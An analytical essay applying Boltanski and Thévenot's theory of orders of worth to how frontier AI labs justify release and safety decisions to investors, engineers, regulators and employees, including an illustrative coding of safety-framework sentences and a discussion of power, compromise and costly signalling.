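# How frontier AI labs justify safety decisions to competing audiences

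## The labs, their audiences and the theory of justification

A frontier AI lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest current capability. These companies regularly decide whether to release a model, who may use it, which requests it should refuse, and when to stop and test further. Such safety decisions usually disadvantage someone, so people inside and outside the company ask for reasons, and they do not all accept the same ones. The French sociologist Luc Boltanski and the economist Laurent Thévenot developed a theory of how people give and attack reasons in public disputes. Researchers can use it to sort reasons by the idea of the common good behind them, and so compare what a lab tells its investors with what it tells a legislature.

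In April 2026 one of these labs, Anthropic, announced a model called Claude Mythos but did not release it to the public. According to Fortune (2026), this was partly because Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release, given how good it was at getting past cybersecurity defences. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. The company was by then confident in its new guardrails, according to Goldman (2026). The release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public.

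Suppose four people ask Anthropic why it delayed a release. An investor wants to know what two months without sales cost, and whether caution attracts customers who would otherwise stay away. An engineer cares little about either and asks how the company measured the danger, how often the guardrails fail, and whether someone else could repeat the tests. A regulator might accept the company's answers to the engineer and still ask who gave a private company the right to decide, and whether the same rule binds its competitors. An employee who joined because of the founders' stated purpose wants to hear that the delay, and the release after it, still serve that purpose.

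Outsiders also draw conclusions that the company did not offer. *A Model Too Powerful to Release*, a column from the American law firm Paul, Weiss, treated the arrival of such a model as reason enough to dismiss talk of an AI bubble. The columnist took a warning about danger as evidence of the technology's progress, and an investor could easily do the same.

### Labs, audiences and documents

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models, and Fortune put its value at $965 billion in June 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation, and a non-profit foundation still controls its business. Both companies are now public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, whose listed parent company, Alphabet, has large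 revenues from other businesses. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is also listed. For years it published its Llama models for anyone to download, which makes its safety decisions harder to reverse because it cannot recall a model once other people have copies.

All four labs answer to customers, many of them businesses that build products on the models and want them to behave predictably. Investors pay for computing and expect a return. Engineers and researchers inside and outside the labs can check technical claims and point out errors. Governments can require some actions and forbid others. Employees have skills that competitors want, so they may leave if they lose confidence in their lab. Most members of the public have no contract with a lab and no vote in it, but they would bear part of the harm if a dangerous model escaped control.

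Labs answer these people in several types of document. A safety framework is a policy that a lab publishes before it needs to apply it. It lists the dangerous capabilities the lab worries about, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for each, the level at which the lab has to strengthen its safeguards. A system card reports the tests and safeguards for one model, and the lab publishes it when it announces that model, as Anthropic did for Mythos on 7 April 2026. Some labs have also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and offshore oil companies wrote them long before AI labs did.

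A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission on a form called the S-1. Investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in it, so the company's lawyers list in detail what might go wrong. After a confidential filing like Anthropic's, the regulator's staff read a draft before investors do. A chief executive's essay has no required form and needs no outside approval. It describes where the technology is heading and why the company should be among those building it. An executive testifying before a legislature doesn't have that freedom, because lawmakers choose the questions and a false answer can be a crime.

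Each document has an intended reader, but others read it too. Journalists go through prospectuses, investors watch hearings, and employees read documents meant for all of these audiences. A lab therefore cannot safely give a reason that only one audience would accept. Boltanski and Thévenot start from a similar point.

### Why a public dispute calls for a common good

*The Sociology of Critical Capacity* (Boltanski and Thévenot, 1999) begins with an ordinary situation in which people who have to do something together realise that it is going wrong, and one of them complains. Both sides then face what Boltanski and Thévenot call an imperative of justification. The critic must support the complaint, and the person criticised must support their conduct, under the same rules of acceptability. In their example, nobody can argue, "I don't agree with you because I don't like your face."

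Their longer example is a collision between two cars. The first driver's wife has fallen ill, his boss has humiliated him and he fears he has cancer. The second driver has just lost his mother, and a publisher has turned down his book. Both men are furious for real reasons unrelated to the accident. To settle the matter without a fight, they have to set aside nearly all of this as private and agree on what is relevant, such as the highway code and the state of the tyres. They can then compare the collision with others of its type. Boltanski and Thévenot call this step establishing an equivalence, which means picking out the respect in which different cases count as the same.

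A chief executive who delays a model may likewise have private reasons, such as an exhausted team or a grudge against a competitor. Those reasons may even have decided the matter, but they would not justify the delay to a stranger. For Boltanski and Thévenot, a justification is legitimate when the speaker could stand by it no matter who walked in. It therefore has to refer to some good that the newcomer shares, which is why disputes in front of an open audience push people towards the common good even when they began with their own interests.

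Secrecy postpones this pressure. When Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale, it limited the model's usefulness for AI research without making this plain to users. It did not have to justify the restriction until people outside the company noticed. Critics then objected, and by the day after the launch, Goldman reported, Anthropic had walked the policy back.

Boltanski and Thévenot accept that force, self-interest and deceit matter a great deal in social life. They temporarily set hidden motives aside because they think that sociologists who explain everything by domination can no longer understand what people are doing when they criticise one another. The disagreement was also personal for Boltanski, who had been one of the main collaborators of Pierre Bourdieu, the leading French sociologist of domination (Cloutier, Gond and Leca, 2017, *Justification, Evaluation and Critique in the Study of Organizations*).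 He and Thévenot had run games in which nurses, salespeople and other professionals sorted strangers into social categories. Players from very different backgrounds could still agree on a classification, and they defended it on grounds of fairness as well as logic.

This choice limits what the study of AI labs can show. Researchers can establish that a company defended a delay by citing measured risk, and that critics attacked it on grounds of public accountability, without learning whether measured risk was why the company waited.

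### What a ranking must satisfy

To find out which reasons people can use in this way, Boltanski and Thévenot collected arguments from real disputes. They also read classic works of political philosophy, because they thought philosophers have to spell out principles that people in a quarrel leave unsaid. Finally, they read handbooks for company staff and paired each with a philosopher. They paired St Augustine with a creativity consultant's guide, and Rousseau with two trade union manuals, one on choosing delegates and one on the union section. They found no suitable French guide to the market, so they paired Adam Smith with a translation of *What They Don't Teach You at Harvard Business School*. They chose all the handbooks from company life because they expected people in one firm to move between several principles in a single day.

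*On Justification* (Boltanski and Thévenot, 2006), the English translation of a French book from 1991, presents the full theory. Its central notion is worth, in French *grandeur*, which also means size or greatness. An order of worth, or kind of worth, is a shared standard of the common good by which people rank persons, things and actions in a dispute. Pfister (2001), in *Les économies de la grandeur*, lists six conditions from the book that a ranking must meet to count as an order of worth. Together, the conditions form a short argument.

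Everyone in the ranking is equally human, which rules out any order that includes slaves or lesser humans. People still differ in their state, so there are at least two levels, arranged on a scale. Everyone has the same capacity to reach any level, and nobody inherits a place. These conditions are in tension because they make people both equal and ranked. The last two conditions reconcile them. Reaching a higher level requires a sacrifice, and the worth of those who reach it benefits everyone, including those lower down.

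Eugenics is the theory's example of a ranking that fails. Like legitimate rankings, it orders people and appeals to the general good, but it fixes their worth for life, so those ranked low can never rise. By this test, a lab could not justify its power over a dangerous technology by saying "we are cleverer than you, so we decide". The argument "we decide because we can show that we do it competently, others can acquire and test that competence, and everyone is safer for it" at least has the right form.

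The investment formula is the sacrifice people must make to rise in worth. *The World of Worth in the Transhuman Condition* (2014) traces it to Boltanski and Thévenot's reading of the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle allows lasting inequalities only if they benefit the disadvantaged. The sacrifice depends on the kind of worth. Civic worth requires people to give up their particular interests for the general one. Famous people give up their secrets and their private life. In the domestic order, which covers families and personal authority, superiors owe duties to those below them. Inspired people accept risk and give up the safety of habit. Industrial worth requires effort now for performance later. The sacrifice is least obvious in the market. Pfister gives the market's formula as opportunism, but the 1999 article describes good market actors as free of personal ties and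 in control of their emotions. Presumably their sacrifice is that they cannot favour a friend or hold on to something they love when offered a good price.

Because of this requirement, critics can usefully ask any lab what it gave up. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told its own investors Anthropic had delayed Mythos because it was short of computing capacity. The report is second-hand and OpenAI is a competitor, so it is poor evidence of what happened. The criticism is still relevant, because if Anthropic could not have served the model to the public anyway, it gave up nothing by holding it back and earns no credit for restraint.

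### The six kinds of worth

Boltanski and Thévenot describe six kinds of worth. For each kind, the last column of the table gives an invented reason for delaying a model.

| Kind of worth | Standard | Accepted evidence | Who counts as worthy | A lab's reason for delaying a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Price, demand, success in competition | Money | Buyers and sellers who spot opportunities | A faulty release would drive business customers to a competitor |
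| Industrial | Measured performance, reliability, planning | Measurements, criteria, statistics | Experts and professionals | The safeguards failed too many tests |
| Civic | The general interest, under rules that apply to all | Laws, official documents, votes | Citizens, and the bodies that represent them | The public should not carry a risk that nobody asked it about |
| Inspired | Vision, calling or conscience, whatever others think | Inner certainty, emotion | Visionaries, artists | The founders started the company to get this right, and will do so even if everyone calls it foolish |
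| Domestic | Personal trust, tradition, authority | Examples, anecdotes, someone's word | Superiors who look after those below them | A senior colleague whom everyone trusts asked for more time |
| Fame | Public recognition | Visible success, being known | Celebrities, opinion leaders | A scandal would ruin the lab's name |

Market and industrial worth are the easiest to confuse, since both belong to business. Boltanski and Thévenot argue that economic life rests on at least these two forms of coordination, and that each has its own test. A product can sell well and still work badly. The two also differ in their relation to time, which matters a good deal in AI. Market worth is momentary, while industrial worth depends on plans, infrastructure and things continuing to work. A company's blog may put "our customers want safe models" and "our models pass these safety tests" in the same paragraph,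 but a fall in demand would refute only the first claim, and a failed test only the second.

Inspired worth does not depend on other people's recognition, which makes it nearly the opposite of fame. In the order of fame, which Boltanski and Thévenot draw from Thomas Hobbes, recognition is the only source of worth. Artists can accept money and prizes, but they never treat their success as the basis of their work's value. A founder who writes about a calling takes the same position and, like a successful artist, has trouble maintaining it once the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

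People appeal to domestic worth whenever they settle a question by asking whom they trust, even in a technology company, where such an appeal can look out of place. "I have known her for ten years and she would never sign off on something dangerous" is a domestic argument. The long-standing civic objection is that arrangements among people who know each other bypass the rules that should hold for everyone. Boltanski and Thévenot observe that French scandals very often expose such arrangements, as when someone reveals that the mayor is a friend or relative of the developer who got the town's building contract.

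The theory ranks no kind of worth above the others in advance, which Cloutier and colleagues call the assumption of symmetry. It therefore does not settle whether public accountability should outweigh technical competence. The kinds of worth also do not belong to particular groups of people. *Remarks on the Nature of Justification* (Susen, 2017) quotes the book's view that the principles of justice are "embedded in situations", and that a normal person can recognise the situation and adjust. Boltanski and Thévenot follow an aeronautical engineer through one day. He designs a test for a prototype, discusses with the sales managers which technical arguments will sell a machine, has lunch with a senator, takes off his tie for a union meeting, goes home to a wife annoyed that he is late, and ends the evening at a young pianist's concert.

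The opening example of four people questioning Anthropic was therefore a simplification. An investor can object to a release on civic grounds, and an employee with shares has a reason to care about the share price. Investors still hear market reasons more often than other people, because they often meet the company in situations set up for a sale.

Safety is missing from the list. People can value it in several ways, so a lab that calls a model safe has not yet said by which standard: few failures in testing, respect for the public's rights, appeal to buyers, or faithfulness to a mission. Environmental disputes raised the same difficulty earlier. Finch, Geiger and Harkness (2017), in *Marketing and compromising for sustainability*, describe how Thévenot and others asked whether people defend nature with the existing kinds of worth, for instance by putting a price on pollution or granting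 rights to animals. People do, but the existing kinds never fully cover their arguments, so these scholars proposed a seventh, "green" worth that takes future generations into account. Boltanski and Thévenot had never treated the number six as fixed. They regard the kinds as products of history, some of which fade while others emerge.

### Tests and three ways to criticise them

People need a test of worth to settle a dispute about worth, because repeating their principles won't settle it. A test is a procedure, with its own accepted evidence, that shows how something ranks. In the 1999 article, the complaint is that a company has given its best computer to a programmer who is not its best. To settle it, the staff have to look at programs, machines and results. Boltanski and Thévenot stress such objects because they stay the same while people argue. For industrial worth the typical test is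 a trial of performance, for market worth a deal, and for civic worth a vote or a demonstration for a just cause.

In *Enlarging Conceptions of Testing Moments and Critical Theory*, Thévenot recalls that he and Boltanski described the model test as an arrangement of people and things from a single "world" (everything that counts by one kind of worth), with other things kept out. He adds that people can rely on an established marker with their eyes closed, or open them and notice what they sacrifice by relying on it. A capability threshold is such a marker. While staff trust it, they can work without reopening the question of what danger means each time a new model arrives. Sooner or later, somebody looks again and asks about a danger for which the lab never set a threshold.

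Critics can attack a test in three ways, and the remedy depends on which one they choose.

The mildest criticism is that the test has a flaw. Everyone agrees on the kind of worth and the kind of evidence, but the critic says the result is wrong, as when a colleague points out that the best computer went to the wrong programmer. An outside researcher might show that a lab underestimated its model's hacking ability by giving it too few attempts at a task. The lab can then repeat the test with more attempts. Pfister calls this a *litige*, a dispute that stays inside one world.

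A shift of worth is a more serious charge. Boltanski and Thévenot's example is a school examination, a mainly industrial test, since it should measure what a pupil can do. A pupil arrives with an elegant jacket, good manners and a distinguished accent, and the teacher, knowingly or not, gives credit for them. The critic accepts examinations but objects that family wealth, which counts elsewhere, affected the marking. The remedy is a new and purer test. At a lab, a critic might similarly complain that the safety team passed a model because the sales department had already promised it to a large customer. The remedy would be to make the safety team independent of the sales department and have it judge the model again.

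A handicap from one world can also distort a person's test in another, which the book, as Pfister reports, calls a transport of misery. Examiners make this mistake when they distrust a sound technical result because the company behind it has a bad reputation. Sometimes the evidence itself belongs to the wrong world, as when a lab offers customer satisfaction figures to show that a model is secure.

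The third criticism, a challenge to the test, disputes the principle behind it. Boltanski and Thévenot return to their example of the examination, which now continues while police beat students demonstrating for civil rights in the street outside. A teacher tells his colleagues that what matters now is solidarity with the students. He may think the examination is perfectly fair and ignores clothes and accents, but he wants to stop it because he thinks the situation calls for a civic test and his colleagues are running an industrial one.

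Someone who holds that no private company should decide alone whether to release a dangerous model is in that teacher's position. The objection would stand even if every measurement were perfect. A company may easily mistake it for a complaint about its tests, improve them, and find the critics as angry as before. It may also make the reverse mistake and respond with a speech about its mission to a researcher who has found a plain error in an evaluation and only wants it run again.

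### Why mixed situations are easy to denounce

The second examination story mixes blackboards, timetables and teachers with slogans, posters and policemen. Boltanski and Thévenot conclude that the less pure a situation is, the easier it is to denounce, because a mixed situation gives critics something to point at. They suspect this is why people usually strip important tests of everything that doesn't belong. No situation is perfectly pure, and Pfister compares the leftover elements to background noise. Participants ignore the noise until it grows too loud, or until someone draws attention to it and argues that it affected the result.

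A decision to release a frontier model mixes different kinds of considerations, and a lab may face test results, a launch date, customer contracts, a public promise and a competitor's announcement in the same week. Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after the share filing. The timing doesn't show why Anthropic released the model then, but critics can use it to argue that market worth had carried over into a judgement about danger. The company could have answered that charge more easily if the two events had been a year apart.

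Labs could try to keep commercial considerations out of a safety decision, for instance by giving it to people with no stake in sales. They cannot do so completely, because a company that sells nothing soon runs out of money to build the models it would test. Finch and colleagues cite Thévenot's description of the business firm as a "compromising device", which must continually reconcile the market's short horizon with industry's long one. Companies normally mix commercial considerations with others, and their managers have to find a way to defend the mixture.

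### Compromise and private arrangement

When the parties disagree about which kind of worth should apply, they can return to a single test if one side gives way. Often they drop the matter instead. Boltanski and Thévenot take this seriously and mention forgiveness, which works because people stop keeping track of who owes what. People may also retreat into what they call relativisation, treating the dispute as a matter of circumstance with no principle at stake. That rarely lasts, because someone eventually asks for a reason again.

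The remaining way out is an agreement across the two worlds, which can take two forms that can look alike from outside. In a compromise, people combine things from both worlds and defend the combination as a common good, without settling which world ranks higher. The book's example is workers' rights. Rights belong to citizens and so to the civic world, while workers, as opposed to idlers, are the worthy people of the industrial world. The phrase joins the two, and most people who use it never ask which principle it rests on. In a private arrangement, the parties make a deal that, according to the book as quoted by Pfister, concerns only the benefits of those involved and does not aim at justification. The deal therefore binds nobody else, it may collapse when one of the parties leaves, and they have no defence to offer if someone demands one in public.

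Suppose a lab withholds a model from general release but lets one large customer use it for a high fee. Both gain, and if neither claims that anyone else does, this is a private arrangement. Now suppose the lab sells early access to the companies that maintain widely used software, and argues that everybody will be safer because these companies can fix flaws in their software before attackers find them. The lab is then offering a compromise, because besides earning money it makes a claim about the general interest that an outsider can examine.

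Compromises are fragile because the parties act as though some higher principle made their two standards comparable, when they could not name one. Boltanski and Thévenot say that such constructions would not survive a test of consistency. For example, if a company promises both safety and growth, it ends the compromise once it says clearly which takes priority when they conflict.

People can make a compromise more durable by building it into an object or institution that depends on both worlds. Cloutier and colleagues recount a study of French camembert, whose small traditional producers faced pressure to mass-produce or go out of business. The outcome was a label of origin for cheese made by the traditional methods. The label ties tradition to the market, because it is accurate only if producers keep those methods and useful only if people buy the cheese. Boltanski and Thévenot suggest that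 whole organisations can also be fairly durable compromises between worlds.

A compromise can also last because people keep repairing it. Finch and colleagues spent six years among companies that supply chemicals to oil producers in the North-East Atlantic, and among the suppliers' customers and regulators. Environmental, technical and commercial standards constantly clashed, and none ever became dominant. The parties treated many of their tests as provisional, and would accept an imperfect one if they could expect it to lead to a better one in the next round of business. An AI lab that publishes a safety framework and undertakes to improve it can get the same patience from its audiences, provided they expect a next round.

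A compromise can lose its claim to serve everyone. Pfister notes that it can become a private arrangement if critics show that it served the common good in name only. In the early access example, critics would only need to compare the companies on the lab's list with the software the public most depends on. If a place on the list turned out to depend on the size of the fee, the lab would have to defend the arrangement as an ordinary sale.

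## How to identify the kind of worth in a company's statement

A company that defends a decision rarely names the standard it is using, so researchers have to infer it from the company's words, using a procedure that another reader could repeat. The procedure most relevant to AI labs comes from a study of a nuclear accident.

In July 2006 a short circuit disconnected a reactor at Forsmark, Sweden, from the grid, and two of its four emergency generators failed to start. The energy company Vattenfall ran the plant as well as nuclear power stations in Germany, where people began to dispute whether it was fit to run them. In *Maintaining Legitimacy* (2011), Gerardo Patriotta, Jean-Pascal Gond and Friederike Schultz studied the reasons people gave in the German dispute.

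Each kind of worth has a list of typical words. Words like "reliable" and "expert" point to industrial worth, "price" and "competitor" to market worth, and "citizens" and "law" to civic worth. A coder looks for passages that give a reason, then uses the lists to decide which kind of worth the reason appeals to. One statement can have several codes. If a manager said that nuclear power keeps electricity cheap and that the engineers have it under control, a coder would enter both market and industrial worth.

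Patriotta and colleagues also counted the justifications to gauge how intensely people were arguing. According to *Traduttore, traditore?* (Grattarola, Gond and Haefliger, 2023), a review of 103 studies that use the theory, the Vattenfall study concluded that a company under attack keeps or repairs its legitimacy by building a broad compromise that justifies the company from several points of view at once.

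Gond later used the same word lists with other colleagues in *To Frack or Not to Frack?* (Gond, Barin-Cruz and colleagues, 2016), a study of shale gas in Québec. They found the lists helpful but no substitute for interpretation, so two of the researchers coded every passage. They identified 640 justifications and gave them 900 codes, because many passages appealed to several kinds of worth. Of these codes, 42% were civic, 17% industrial and 12% market.

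### Coding three sentences from a safety framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI companies' frameworks against a list of criteria and quotes the passages used to support each score. Three sentences from one company's framework show how coding works. No published study has coded them by kind of worth, so the codes below are illustrative and based only on the quoted words.

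In the first sentence, the company says it believes building advanced AI systems "will bring enormous societal value". In the second, it warns of "serious negative externalities on society", including "catastrophic risks to public security and wellbeing". In the third, it says it plans to adapt its "safety measures and commitments" over time, "in line with empirical observation of risks".

A coder begins by asking what each sentence defends. The first defends building the systems, the second explains why the company needs a safety policy, and the third defends changing that policy later. A sentence that defends nothing, such as one giving the company's address, gets no code. The coder then marks the words that suggest a kind of worth and asks what evidence would count against the claim. This last step matters most because words alone are often misleading.

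A coder can't tell from the word list alone whether "societal" refers to civic worth, because every order of worth, including the market, has to benefit everyone. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of narratives about AI risk, quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's view that markets "are how we take care of people we don't know". Andreessen is defending market worth partly by pointing to its benefit to strangers. To code the company's sentence, one would need to know whether the value is supposed to reach society through sales, better technology or public decisions, and the company doesn't say. One coder might enter civic worth because of "societal" and another market worth because of "value", so the safest course is to leave the sentence uncoded.

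The second sentence takes the term "externality" from economics, where it means a harm that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't reflected in the price, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. The company uses it to admit that buyers and sellers could endanger people who never agreed to the risk. This is a civic criticism of the market, but a coder might add market worth because the term is economic. Coders can avoid the confusion by recording separately which worth a speaker relies on and which one the speaker criticises.

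The third sentence is the easiest to classify. Observation is industrial evidence, and a measurement could show that the company had set its safeguards too low. Only the word "commitments" is ambiguous, because a company makes a commitment to somebody, and a coder who takes that to be the public would add civic worth. But the company ties the commitment to observed risk and mentions no one whose consent it would need before changing it.

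| Phrases | One coder | Another coder | Point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "enormous societal value" | Civic | Market | Whether naming society as the beneficiary is enough |
| "negative externalities", "public security" | Civic | Civic and market | Whether to code a market term used against the market |
| "commitments", "empirical observation of risks" | Industrial | Industrial and civic | Whether the company owes a revisable promise to the public |

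The first coder finds market worth in none of the three sentences and the second finds it in two, though both read carefully. The totals depend on a few rules like these, so a study has to publish the rules with its figures.

Researchers usually check such rules by having two people code the same text separately. The share of cases on which they agree is a poor measure, because two people who guessed would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa is a common correction, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each find inspired worth in 10 of 100 sentences, but never in the same one, they still agree on the 80 sentences that neither marked. Chance alone would give 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is about −0.11, which is worse than guessing. The problem is serious for rare codes, such as inspired worth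 and fame in the Québec study, which made up 2% and 1% of the codes.

A code also doesn't measure how good a sentence is, because a company can appeal to industrial worth in a sentence that commits it to very little. The evaluators assessed whether this company had shown that it manages risk well. They gave it 25% for its "tone from the top", citing the first two sentences, and 10% for its risk culture, citing the third.

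### What researchers have coded in AI

Researchers have applied the theory to AI mainly by studying organisations that use AI. *Generative AI at the crossroads of values* (Rughiniș, Vulpe and Țurcanu, 2025) analyses AI guidelines from Ivy League universities, leading British universities and major academic publishers. Civic worth, in the form of integrity and accountability, dominated in both sectors. Universities made more room than publishers for industrial worth, meaning efficiency, and for project worth, a later addition to the theory that ranks people by how well they adapt and form connections.

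The two sectors also set different tests. Universities let teaching staff decide whether to authorise the use of AI, which Rughiniș and colleagues read as domestic worth because it preserves a traditional hierarchy. Publishers insisted that a human take responsibility for the text and refused to accept AI as an author. They allowed AI for some technical tasks, a compromise that permits a little efficiency while keeping AI out of the scholarly contribution. In both sectors the main tension was between industrial efficiency and inspired authenticity.

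This study shows that coders can apply the categories to rules about AI. Its results don't carry over to AI labs, because a university that regulates essays doesn't sell the model and has little reason to mention competitors.

No published study appears to have coded frontier labs' documents by orders of worth, though several come close. *The Stories We Govern By* compares the values of Andreessen with those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on AI agents, many of whom answered ethical questions by talking about law, company policy or business practice. The study sorted their reasoning into customer-centric, design-centric and ethics-centric frameworks. The first two resemble market and industrial worth, but the researchers built the categories from the interviews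 and don't attach a test to each. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) has the closest material, a lab's own safety framework, but it covers which safety practices the policy guarantees rather than the standard OpenAI uses to defend them.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Many critics doubt that the labs' stated reasons are the real ones. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, credits Anthropic with seriousness for its 79-page "constitution", which sets out how its Claude models should behave, but sees little in history to suggest that corporate ethics survive pressure from quarterly earnings. He gives the example of OpenAI, which he says insisted for two years that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI and then announced personalised advertisements in January 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk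 Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looks at staffing instead. By a rough estimate, the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

Some critics also suspect that warnings about AI help to sell it. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's prediction that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself unaided. The article sets such warnings beside the record sums the labs are raising. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, finds the company's actions understandable and its way of justifying them unique. It argues that these justifications both fuel cynicism about Anthropic and give the company its "magic".

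Each of these charges calls for different evidence. Public documents will almost never settle whether executives are lying, though internal messages or testimony might. Abiri's charge is closer to a prediction, because a company may believe what it says and still abandon it once it becomes expensive. The company's later conduct can confirm or refute that. The charge that safety talk benefits the company may be true even if no one is insincere, because people often have two motives for the same act and can't say which is stronger.

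Boltanski replies to the general suspicion in *Sociology of Critique or Critical Theory?* (Boltanski, Honneth and Celikates, 2014), a published conversation with the German philosopher Axel Honneth. He objects to Bourdieu's picture of people as always calculating yet unconscious of their motives, with only the sociologist able to see the truth. Boltanski had studied thousands of letters in which readers of the newspaper *Le Monde* complained about all sorts of things, and had asked a group of people to rate the letters from normal to crazy. The raters and the letter writers shared what he calls a grammar of normality. People who want to be heard have to respect that grammar whether or not they are sincere, so researchers can study it without knowing what people really think.

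For AI labs, this reply is right up to a point, because even an insincere reason gives critics a standard to judge a lab by. Abiri can hold the advertisements against OpenAI because the company had publicly argued against advertising. If it had kept silent, the announcement would have looked like an ordinary business decision. But counting a lab's reasons doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on its promise. For that, they need to know what the lab did in the past when keeping its word cost money.

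### Power and the outcome of a dispute

Even sincere reasons might make no difference if the stronger side wins anyway. *On Justification* leaves power aside, and Gond and colleagues tried to account for it by studying the fracking dispute in Québec. Fracking pumps water, sand and chemicals into a well at high pressure to crack rock and release gas, and critics feared it would poison groundwater.

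The gas industry began with most of the advantages. The provincial government supported it and could issue permits without landowners' consent, because the Crown owns what is underground. Yet by October 2012 the province had a de facto moratorium on exploration. To explain this, the researchers coded both the reasons people gave and the power they used. They took four forms of power from the political theorist Steven Lukes: authority, coercion, manipulation (for example, keeping an issue off the agenda) and domination, which makes an arrangement look natural or inevitable.

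The government first sent the issue to the province's office for public hearings on the environment. It told the office to study how to set up the industry, excluded a moratorium from the office's mandate and left sceptical experts off the committee. Meanwhile, the industry negotiated directly with local people to start drilling quickly. Such tactics are hard to defend as serving a common good, so the industry let others speak for it, first the government and later Lucien Bouchard, a respected former premier of Québec. Gond and colleagues call this delegation. One interviewee thought hiring Bouchard was clever but came "far too late".

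The opponents also used power, but in a way that gave them more arguments. They recruited mayors, artists and more than 100 scholars, who could each appeal to a standard that the activists could not have used as credibly alone. By January 2011, inspectors had found leaks in 19 of 31 wells. The organisers of the hearings scheduled citizens last, after hours of industry experts, but the citizens did get to speak. In February, the office reported that nobody knew enough about the effects of shale gas. The government had expected to control the forum it created, but after the report it could no longer back the industry openly.

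So power limited which reasons people could give, and the reasons they gave limited how they could later use power. But the researchers chose Québec because it was an extreme case, so it can't show how often the weaker side wins. They interviewed 12 insiders because newspapers would have missed the covert tactics, and nine other people refused to meet them despite personal connections. A researcher who has only an AI lab's publications to code likewise can't rule out that someone settled the matter in private.

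According to Gond and colleagues, Boltanski's later work adds that powerful people sometimes present a change as unavoidable, and so dismiss every alternative as backward. Coders should record this kind of argument separately. Someone who argues that a technology will arrive whatever anyone does has not yet appealed to any kind of worth, because they haven't claimed that its arrival is good.

### Too few categories, or too loose

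The Québec coders used seven categories, the original six plus the "green" worth that Thévenot and a co-author had described in 1993. Green worth received 19% of all codes, more than industrial or market worth. With only the original six, the coders would have had to force that material into other categories or discard it. Anyone coding statements about AI could have the same problem with arguments about future generations and the survival of humanity.

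Honneth's work points to a different gap. He explains social conflict by people's need for recognition, meaning their wish to belong as full members with equal rights. In a small study of young working-class people in Berlin, he found that shame was central to how they saw their place in society, and that they did not find it easy to talk about it openly. A coder of public arguments would miss that shame because nobody turned it into an argument. Boltanski comes close to conceding this in the same conversation when he says that radical demands often draw on personal experience others do not share, and that the most effective way to reject a claim is to treat it as abnormal. Anyone who codes a debate about AI from newspapers and company documents will therefore over-represent people who already know how to sound reasonable.

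The two theories also disagree about whether people share the values by which they judge one another's contributions. Sobottka and Saavedra observe in *Justificação, reconhecimento e justiça* that these values clearly diverge for Boltanski, while for Honneth they are apparently shared. If Honneth is right, coders who put an engineer's reasons and a regulator's in separate columns may be exaggerating the conflict, since the two could be disagreeing about how to apply the same standard.

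Researchers can add a new kind of worth when an argument doesn't fit the existing ones, but if they could do this every time, the theory would fit any argument and explain nothing. The six conditions in *On Justification* limit such additions. A proposed "safety worth" would need its own scale, its own sacrifice and a benefit for everyone. People would also need a test for it that didn't simply borrow from engineering or law.

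Grattarola and colleagues worry less about the number of categories than about how management researchers use them. The theory developed alongside the idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people with limited time and information look for an acceptable option rather than the best one. Grattarola and colleagues find that later studies mostly dropped this idea and wrote as if moral principles competed only with cold calculation. The omission matters for safety frameworks. A lab may set a capability threshold at a certain level because that was the level its staff could test for by the deadline. A coder would correctly record the justification as industrial worth, but convenience would better explain why the lab chose that level.

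They also think that methods lag behind theory. Most disputes run for years and at several levels at once, from a regulator's office to a single team, but researchers tend to reconstruct them afterwards from documents. Grattarola and colleagues recommend following disputes as they unfold and using computers to analyse large volumes of text. Both approaches would still require judgement about sentences like the three above.

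### Institutional logics and costly signals

Researchers use two other approaches to study similar questions. One, institutional logics, starts from large institutions such as the market, the state, the professions and the family. Each has its own habits and assumptions, which people bring with them into organisations. For instance, a scientist who moves from a university to an AI lab may still expect to publish, without ever having argued that they should be able to. This approach can explain such lasting patterns even if nobody questions them.

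Boltanski and Thévenot's theory of worth is useful when somebody objects to an arrangement. Grattarola and colleagues describe companies that reconcile technical creativity with managerial efficiency by giving specialists and managers separate career ladders. A student of institutional logics would ask where the two ladders came from and why they persist. The theory of worth would help if an engineer complained that the managers' ladder pays better and the company had to say why that is fair.

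Costly signalling, an idea the economist Michael Spence developed in the 1970s, addresses the sincerity problem that coding leaves open. An action is evidence about a person or company only if it would cost a pretender too much. It separates careful labs from careless ones if it costs a careful lab less than a reputation for care is worth, and a careless lab more. If that reputation is worth $100 million, and an outside inspection would cost a careful lab $20 million in repairs but a careless one $150 million, only the careful lab will invite the inspectors. If the repairs would cost each lab $20 million, both will invite the inspectors, and the invitation won't show which lab is careful.

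The theory of worth also demands a sacrifice, but there it helps to make a high rank fair, whereas in signalling a cost makes a claim believable. A regulator could see the $20 million inspection, conclude that the lab is as careful as it says, and still object that no private company should make the decision alone.

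## Industrial worth: safety as measurement and engineering

When a lab defends a release to engineers, it talks mostly about tests. It argues that researchers can measure whether a model has a dangerous capability. It says it can set a capability threshold in advance, so that everyone knows which result calls for stronger safeguards, and then show that those safeguards are good enough. If the model and its safeguards pass, the lab concludes that it has good reason to release the model.

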